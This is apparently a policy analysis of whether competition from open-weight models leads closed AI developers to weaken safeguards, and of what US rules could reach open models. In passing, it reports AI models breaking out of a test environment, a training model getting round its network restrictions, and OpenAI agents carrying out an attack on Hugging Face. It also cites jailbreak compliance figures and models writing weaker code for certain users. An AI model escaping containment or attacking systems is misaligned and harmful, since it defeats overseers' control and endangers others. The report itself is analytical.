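If running the closed model costs $3 a unit, the developer can still profit from the laboratory but not from the security team. The laboratory has less reason to leave because it still gets a better model than the open one, but it would lose that advantage if open models caught up with the weaker closed model. The 5% for the software team is a guess, because Anthropic's figure was an upper limit for all Fable 5 sessions at launch, and the stricter cyber filter came later.

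For buyers who value safeguards, such as the banks in the earlier example, the residual penalty could be zero or even a gain.

The size of r matters for a mandate only if the mandate requires the filters. If a law made every closed developer block cyber and biology work as strictly as Fable 5 does, security teams would get the same refusals from every closed company and could avoid them only by using an open-weight model. The residual penalty on sales to those teams would then be almost as large as the full safety penalty. Current state laws let a closed developer loosen its filters after revising its framework, so the part of the penalty that these laws impose is mostly the cost of reports and audits.

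The total penalty could still be large if security teams and biology laboratories make up a big part of the market. The House committees' three examples do not show whether they do, because the committees describe the examples as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Mozilla's survey asked developers about the difficulties of using open models, not why they left closed ones. The OpenRouter figures count tokens and do not include customers' reasons for choosing a model.

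Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 make it possible to measure the effect of refusals separately from price. Kilo ran the same tests on the model before the June suspension and again on 4 July, after Anthropic had added the stricter cyber filter, to see how often another model answered in its place. With customer records, a researcher could check whether software teams moved more of their work to open-weight models in July than other customers did. The researcher could also check whether people with health and biology questions returned to Fable 5 after the August update, when the filter interrupted them less. Fable 5's price would have to stay the same during each comparison, and the researcher would need to account for new open models released in the same weeks.

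## Have closed developers lowered their safeguards to compete with open models?

No public evidence clearly shows a closed developer weakening the safeguards on an existing product because of an open-weight rival. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies that let them do less for safety if other developers do less. OpenAI also entered the open-weight market with gpt-oss, probably in part because of open competition. But in the second half of 2026 both companies mostly tightened their controls, delayed training and held back models, and OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors as a result.

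### What would show that an open model was the cause

Closed developers change their safeguards for many reasons unrelated to open-weight models. They correct filters that block harmless requests, respond to closed rivals, obey governments and react to accidents.

Suppose a closed developer stops blocking requests for code that exploits security flaws. Open-weight competition would be the likely cause if a downloadable model already wrote such code well, no closed competitor's model would write it, and security customers had been leaving for the downloadable model. If another closed company had loosened its filter the week before, competition with that company would be a better explanation, because the leading closed companies are usually closer to each other in capability than to the best open models.

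To count as lowering safeguards, the change must also give users more help with dangerous tasks than before. A filter that stops catching students' biology questions makes the product more attractive without making it less safe.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release. Safeguards against misuse can include refusals, monitoring and limits on access. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development too.

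The framework also applies when "another frontier AI model developer" releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that kind of ability. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

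The clause covers all rivals and does not mention open-weight models, but an open release would fit it more easily than a closed one. OpenAI can download an open model and test both its abilities and its refusals, but can examine a closed rival's filters only from outside. It is also easy to stay more protective than a rival whose safeguards users can strip out. If OpenAI's protections rated 8 on an invented ten-point scale and an open model's rated 1, OpenAI could cut its own to 2 and still be more protective. The requirement not to raise overall risk is therefore the real limit on how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards.

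An open-weight model may already meet the trigger. The High cyber threshold includes automating the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. Even so, no adjustment under the clause seems to have been made public by early December 2026. Since OpenAI must announce any adjustment, the lack of an announcement is reasonable evidence that it has not made one.

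However, OpenAI could take open models into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards on other companies' models. This part of the framework does not require a public announcement or a comparison with the less careful rival. The group could therefore accept a weaker filter because a dangerous open model was already available, and outsiders might never learn that the open model had influenced the decision.

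The April 2025 revision also narrowed OpenAI's commitments by no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It kept its separate ban on using its products for political manipulation. OpenAI's explanation does not mention competitors, so this change is weak evidence that closed developers lower their safeguards to compete with open models.

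OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and by August it had concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. No replacement seems to have been published by early December, so the April 2025 wording is the latest available.

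### Anthropic's pause and its lead over competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

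The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. This is close to the argument for a low-safeguard floor, but Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it did not present version 3.0 as a response to existing pressure.

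The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans include keeping its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, even if rivals are less careful.

Anthropic's commitment to pause depends on its rivals. It promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has contributed to a dramatic acceleration in progress, such as a doubling of its pace.

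The policy refers to "competitors" and "other AI developers" and does not single out open-weight models when discussing rivals. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model in March and expects a closed rival to match it in May and an open-weight developer to match it in September. The closed rival would end Anthropic's lead first. But if a mandate made every closed developer wait until its models were safe, the open-weight developer would be the nearest competitor still free to move ahead. Its progress could then end Anthropic's promise to delay, although the mandate would still apply.

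| | OpenAI, April 2025 text | Anthropic, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Wording for rivals | "another frontier AI model developer" | "competitors" and "other AI developers" |
| What a rival's conduct can change | The safeguards OpenAI requires for one kind of ability | Whether Anthropic must delay a highly capable model |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |
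| What the public learns | OpenAI must announce the adjustment | Anthropic must explain the comparison in a risk report, which it may redact |

The change in version 3.0 is smaller than it appears. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose writer takes significant responsibility for the update, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

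Anthropic has since activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The criticism Techkoll describes was about Anthropic's race towards AI that can build itself, not about lowering safeguards to match open models.

Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations in the field adopted similar ones. Like OpenAI's clause, this covers developers in general. In a framework published the same month, Meta reserved its strictest category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched what others already offered was less likely to qualify. Meta later said that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in its framework, so it did not present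 that release as an exception justified by competition.

### How marginal-risk reasoning can lower the standard over time

To calculate marginal risk, a developer estimates how much harm people could do with the new model and subtracts its estimate of how much they could do without it. If the difference is small, the developer may decide that the release is acceptable even though the total risk is high.

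The reasoning is sensible in some cases. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and a closed model's filter blocks them all. If they could all get equally good help from an open-weight model, the filter would prevent no attacks and would get in the way of security staff. But if 30 of them could not run the open model or needed the more capable closed one, removing the filter would help 30 more attackers. The effect of removing it depends on how good the open model is and how easily people can use it. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to overestimate both.

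The problem is larger when several developers reason this way in turn. Suppose existing tools lead to 100 serious attacks a year, and each developer accepts a release that adds no more than 5%. The first release raises the number to 105, and the second can raise it to about 110 because its developer starts from 105. After ten such releases there are about 163 attacks a year, although no developer broke its own rule. A developer that compared every release with the original 100, and refused to let the total rise by more than 10%, would accept only the first.

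Open-weight releases make the increase harder to reverse, because downloaded copies keep working.

OpenAI and Anthropic have partly guarded against this drift by fixing some of the baselines they compare models with. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a model can still meet it even if newer open models offer the same help. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. Fixed baselines do not determine how strong the safeguards must be once a model crosses a threshold.

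Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 but still trained a stricter cyber filter.

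Moonshot's standard for publishing weights loosens as closed models become better at hacking. If closed developers then cited Moonshot's model as a reason to loosen their filters, both sides could keep loosening their standards without breaking their own policies. The state laws offer some protection against this, since they don't let a large developer exclude a risk just because another AI model already poses it.

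### gpt-oss as a response to open competition

OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss weights in August 2025 is the strongest case of competition from open models changing a closed developer's behavior. OpenAI had not published the weights of a new large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed a different open-source strategy. His statement and its timing suggest that open models influenced the decision, though OpenAI may also have wanted to reach customers who needed to run a model themselves.

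OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists publishing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new safety review. It also calls for testing what the model can do after fine-tuning, because users will be able to fine-tune it. In July, OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model to do more safety testing.

OpenAI's researchers then tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained a copy on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained a copy to solve hacking challenges in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI's paper on these tests, the altered copies performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold in both areas. Gpt-oss did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do in biology, though it might have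 done so slightly.

The comparison with o3 mattered most because it placed the model below High. The framework's requirements for High safeguards therefore did not apply, and OpenAI did not need to use its clause about rivals. The comparison with other open models, a marginal-risk argument, supported the same decision.

One criticism is that a test before release can't show what a model will be able to do later. OpenAI's own framework treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. OpenAI also cannot withdraw the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

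The release added a less protected product, less capable than OpenAI's best closed models, without lowering the protection on ChatGPT or OpenAI's other hosted services. In October 2025, OpenAI also published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check content against a safety policy written by the user, which other companies can use to add safeguards to open models.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

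If competition from open models were pushing closed developers towards a low-safeguard floor, 2026 should have produced looser filters and faster releases, because open models came close to the best closed ones in several areas. OpenAI and Anthropic took these steps instead:

| When | Company | Action | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | To strengthen safeguards after its models broke out of a test environment |
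| September | OpenAI | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training had got round its network restrictions |
| By November | OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet its safety standards |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January | To meet higher safety and security standards |
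| November | Anthropic | Paused the general release of new advanced models | To let safety and security measures keep up |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports the August pause, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of the September stoppage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence that they behave as intended. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports the pause in Anthropic's releases.

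These measures take money and time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

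OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its own models, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to an open-weight rival without such incidents. Anthropic's delay is better evidence. Dario Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It was also preparing to go public, which may have given it another reason to appear careful.

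If Anthropic feared losing its lead during the delay of at least six weeks, its closed American rivals were the more immediate reason to hurry. Amodei put the gap between leading American companies at a few months and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over another American company, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

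Competition from open models might still have shortened these pauses. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) against stopping AI development altogether, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so he may partly have their developers in mind. But he would have the same concern if those developers kept their weights private, so his argument does not show that publishing weights shortened the pauses.

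Amodei accepts that competition can drive companies to cut back on safety, but he argues that Anthropic can also create a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He also claims Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, but says at other times it does not, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions. He also considers its safety practices woefully inadequate, even if other companies copy them.

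Anthropic has strengthened at least one safeguard that open-weight developers could not apply to downloaded copies of their models. It aimed to build an automated system that could find ways past its weapons classifiers as effectively as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

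### Looser limits for vetted users

The closest thing to a recent loosening is the growth of programmes that place fewer restrictions on approved users. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group. On 5 November, it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on its *Safety* news page. Anthropic's policy lists filter exemptions for trusted users among its protections against weapons misuse.

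OpenAI's framework also counts limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard. This is meant to let a hospital's security team get help finding flaws while a stranger making the same request is refused. The protection depends on how well the company checks applicants and detects misuse by approved users.

Open models probably make these programmes more urgent. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. Publishing the weights of capable models is one of the main ways such abilities spread. But Anthropic was already planning a tiered access system in October 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 and the open models that rivalled closed ones in 2026, so competition from open models cannot have been the original reason for its programme.

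OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after Hugging Face had turned to an open-weight model. This case comes closest to the pattern that the floor argument predicts. But OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack that Hugging Face was investigating, so OpenAI had a strong reason to help whether or not an open model existed. OpenAI also kept the restrictions in place for the public.

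Anthropic's change to Fable 5's biology filter in August is weaker evidence, because Anthropic said it was meant to stop blocking harmless questions. Some users frustrated by the old filter might have switched to an open model, but they might also have switched to another closed model, including Anthropic's own Opus 5. A stronger case would need both customer records showing that biologists were leaving for open-weight models and tests showing that the new filter allowed dangerous requests that the old one blocked.

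## What rules could reach open models, and what would they cost?

The most direct ways for US lawmakers to bring open-weight models under a mandate are to require tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, however its developer distributes it, and to put duties on the companies that store and run published weights. Neither rule would recover copies people have already downloaded, and Chinese developers would comply only if they wanted access to American customers or Beijing agreed to similar rules. Licences and export bans would go further, but they would take useful tools away from researchers, small companies and security teams, and courts might strike some of them down. No such federal law appears to have passed by early December 2026.

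### The July 2026 dispute

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their price, and its debut in July pushed the Trump administration towards restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that officials weighed sanctions against Chinese developers they accuse of distilling American models. A September Lawfare article quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table", and mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Bessent also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards yet.

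Microsoft organised an open letter against restrictions, dated 24 July. By 2 August it had 235 company signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Google and OpenAI signed after initially holding back, so the closed developers did not act as a bloc. The signatories argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because outsiders cannot detect some of their failures and a few providers become single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation.

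Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business model. He argues more broadly that rules presented as safety measures would lead to regulatory capture, entrenching the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger is the same whether or not the weights are published, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese military. He also worries about cyberattacks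 and biological attacks, for which open models may be riskier. But he argued that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since they are unlikely to be the attackers.

He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open models widen access and strengthen competition, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thinks a biological attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years.

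Sacks's charge fits a ban on Chinese open models better than it fits mandatory tests. A ban would remove competitors without burdening Anthropic, and Amodei acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies, whereas Anthropic's own models would be among the first to need the tests.

The cost of testing could still favour large companies, because they can spread it over far more sales than a start-up that gives its weights away. Amodei welcomed industry proposals that exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Such an exemption would spare most small developers, but not one whose model was good enough to compete with the leading models.

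### Testing models by capability

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make testing compulsory. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could take 30 more. A developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

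A rule like this would end open models' exemption under the voluntary federal framework. But the same test would be harder for an open model to pass, because downloaders could leave off any filter its developer added to fix a bad result.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a broader version of this objection. Closed developers control how people use their models, so they can comply more easily with licensing, export controls and uncertain liability rules. The article also warns of a "regulatory cliff", where open developers that cross a size threshold suddenly face liability with no clear way to comply. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce.

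Even so, the article accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release, with the results going to bodies such as CAISI or AISI. Amodei wants something close to this, and the two differ mainly over how much evidence should justify a restriction. Amodei replies that testing should supply the evidence, including on whether developers can make open weights safer, for instance by confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that they remove before publication. MacCarthy goes further and argues that reviews will be ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails.

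Who does the testing also matters. Gottheimer said at an event in November that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

A capability threshold can also miss open models if it rises with the frontier, because a model that trails by four to seven months may never reach it. A fixed threshold will cover open models once they catch up with it. If a law set the threshold at the ability of the best closed models of September 2026, it would, at that lag, start to cover open models between January and April 2027.

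Testing does little about developers abroad. Amodei says it would have to be global and include the Chinese government to be effective. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China would benefit too. Until then, a 60-day review that bound only American developers could use up about half of a four-month lead over Chinese models. A review also covers only the developer's own version. MeriTalk reports that substantial modifications would need a new review, but someone who anonymously removes a model's refusals is unlikely to submit the result to the NSA.

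### Duties on hosting providers and repositories

The common objection to banning a published model is that nobody could enforce the ban. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that most people need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and American law can reach all of these. He compares the ban to gun laws and copyright, which governments enforce even though some people break them. In his view, a ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't want to use them.

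If MacCarthy is right, banning businesses from using open models that fail a safety test would do more to limit competition from those models than to stop attackers. Airbnb would not run its customer support on an illegal model, so a closed developer would no longer lose Airbnb's business to one. Someone planning a cyberattack has less reason to care whether a model is legal. Amodei, who is concerned with attackers, starts from the same fact when he argues against a ban on business use. The lost competition doesn't weaken MacCarthy's case, which covers only models that fail the test.

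Lawmakers could also leave the models available and require hosting providers to screen requests, check customers' identities or report misuse. If hosts had to run safeguards equivalent to the closed developer's, buyers would get the same refusals from either model. In the first pricing example, the closed developer could then charge $1 more. Filters as cheap as Anthropic's latest would add little to a host's costs.

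Congress has considered a narrower duty for cloud companies. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) describes a bill to help providers flag suspicious behaviour and report misuse by American adversaries. The bill aims to stop Chinese organisations from using advanced American chips through the cloud, so it would not require hosts to put safeguards on open models.

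A duty on hosts, unlike one on developers, would reach Chinese models without their developers' cooperation. But it would not apply abroad, so customers could buy access from a host overseas. It also would not reach companies that run the weights themselves. Few buyers could do that with Kimi K3, but Muse Spark Open runs on much more modest hardware. Requiring repositories to remove the weights would make new copies harder to find, though people who already had a copy could pass it on.

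### Export controls, chips and distillation

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, describes how the Biden administration extended them in January 2025 to the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights. A company could therefore need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to post them for everybody. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls.

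In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic's hosted models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the department's letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when a product might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had not previously treated a customer's access to a model as an export.

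Applying the same order to an open-weight developer would amount to a ban on publication, since a developer can't post a file for everyone and keep it from foreigners. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, objects that developers would have to check their customers' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. An August 2026 article on the same site argues that shutting down American open-weight work probably couldn't slow China and would lead governments, universities and start-ups to build on Chinese models. Export controls also don't stop Chinese weights from coming in, because they apply to what leaves the United States.

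Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, although a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. Amodei would apply the controls to chips, because China can make only a limited number of advanced ones and cannot train models more powerful than America's without them. He would also act against distillation, which lets Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that draft legislation by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify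 Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models this way and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them.

These measures would widen closed developers' lead, letting them charge more. Open models would arrive later or be weaker, but they would be no safer, and those already available would keep working. Open-model advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models whose developers never distilled anything. Amodei and the letter's signatories both favor targeted legal and commercial rules, but applying them requires proof that a particular developer copied, and the public evidence so far is mostly circumstantial.

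China may restrict its own models. In July, Chinese regulators were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that might limit the transfer of weights overseas, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. By October there was a formal proposal. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing wants to show that it can cut off the supply, but not to do so now. A cut-off would reduce the pressure on American closed developers more than any American rule on this list, but Thorbecke thinks it would probably be worse for start-ups and research institutions abroad than for China's own industry.

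### Licences and the First Amendment

A licensing law would require developers to get government permission before releasing certain models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators could borrow from how the United States certifies aircraft designs, approves medicines in stages and requires nuclear plants to prevent accidents. Some proposals would also apply to users. AI Frontiers describes repeated bipartisan bills that would have allowed open release only of low-risk frontier models and made it a crime to upload other models, or even to download them. Of these ideas, only a ban on downloading comes close to covering the copies people already have, and it would be very hard to enforce.

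Licensing raises the free-speech objection most sharply, because the government would decide what people may publish before they publish it. Lawyers disagree about whether the US Constitution's First Amendment protects weights as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly give instructions to machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* reaches a similar view, that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

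Another article in Lawfare contends that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. The article concedes that the government could still regulate AI systems under this standard.

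Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, extends the objection to safeguards. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and designs guardrails. If courts agreed, they could also strike down a law that told closed developers which requests to refuse, or one that required hosts to run particular filters. A requirement to test a model and report the results would probably be easier to defend.

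Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme because nobody yet knows how courts will classify weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out such protections by requiring the censor to act quickly, go to court itself and carry the burden of proof. The American AI Security Act has a deadline, and a developer can go ahead if the government misses it. A draft Senate bill would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, but the company, not the government, would have to start the case.

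Even a licensing requirement that survived a court challenge would bind only publishers whom American courts can reach. A Chinese developer could release its weights in China without a licence.

### Government purchasing bans

The government has more freedom when it acts as a customer. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October by Gottheimer and Representative Nick LaLota, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Under the bill, an agency could not buy a coding tool built on one of Moonshot's models, as Anysphere's was. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have the government keep a public list of models from foreign adversaries, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025).

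Supporters can point to risks to the buyer. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, tested four Chinese coding models and reported in June 2026 that three of them produced less secure code if the prompt identified the user as a US government employee. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model, but a buyer cannot easily rule one out.

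A purchasing ban based on where a model comes from does little about safeguards. It would allow an American model with its refusals removed but exclude a carefully filtered Chinese one. The ban also doesn't cover most customers, though it could affect them indirectly, because a software company that sells to both agencies and private firms may prefer to maintain one product without Chinese models.

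### Antitrust protection in exchange for tested releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, favours offering customers a better open model over banning the Chinese ones. American developers are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as distillation. The institute proposes requiring any developer that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

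The proposal is meant to address the reasons customers choose Chinese models. American companies release open models too irregularly for businesses to plan around them, and they use more restrictive licences. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones.

American open models may also resist abuse better when users leave them unaltered. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, OpenAI's gpt-oss withstood hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, while the American reference models complied with 8%. Even without a law requiring it, a business that switched from DeepSeek to an unaltered American open model would therefore probably get better safeguards, though an attacker could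 still remove them.

The institute admits that the range of models suitable for such releases may be narrow. A model has to be good enough to compete with the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so good that it threatens its developer's intellectual property. A promised schedule could also pressure evaluators to pass a model on time. Closed developers would still face the residual penalty, because the plan adds cheap competitors. The plan would bind only companies that chose to claim the protection, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could decline it if they thought the releases would hurt them more than cooperation would help.

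### Benefits that a rule could destroy

Any host can offer an open model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A safety duty that applied to every host would preserve that benefit, but a ban on the models would not. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further and treats lost sales at closed developers as ordinary competition. It argues that free substitutes are no great threat if customers keep paying for the best models, and that if they stop, customers have judged that the extra ability isn't worth the price. This is persuasive when a customer wants a cheaper chatbot, but less so when the model is cheaper or easier to use partly because it lacks a filter that protects strangers, who have no say in the purchase.

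Researchers would lose more from a ban than from a review before release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can alter and study open models more freely than closed ones. Much work also builds on earlier releases. AI Frontiers counted over 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2025. A rule that made repositories remove a model could lead to the removal of its derivatives too, while a review before release would not affect existing models and would delay new ones by weeks.

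The clearest evidence about defenders' tools is still a single case, in which Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked its investigators. Vetted access to closed models might be enough in many other cases. In this case, a ban on Chinese models would have left the investigators with fewer options, but filters on hosted services would not have stopped them, because they ran the model on their own servers.

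Open weights also give customers control that a contract cannot. AI Frontiers points out that a business can run an open model without showing its data to the developer, while a closed developer can only promise to keep data private. The June order against Anthropic showed another reason customers may want that control. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports French president Emmanuel Macron's warning at the G7 summit that if the United States can "turn off the switch" overnight, it will damage American AI companies and the economies that build on their products. The article also describes Chinese open models as "free of an American off switch".

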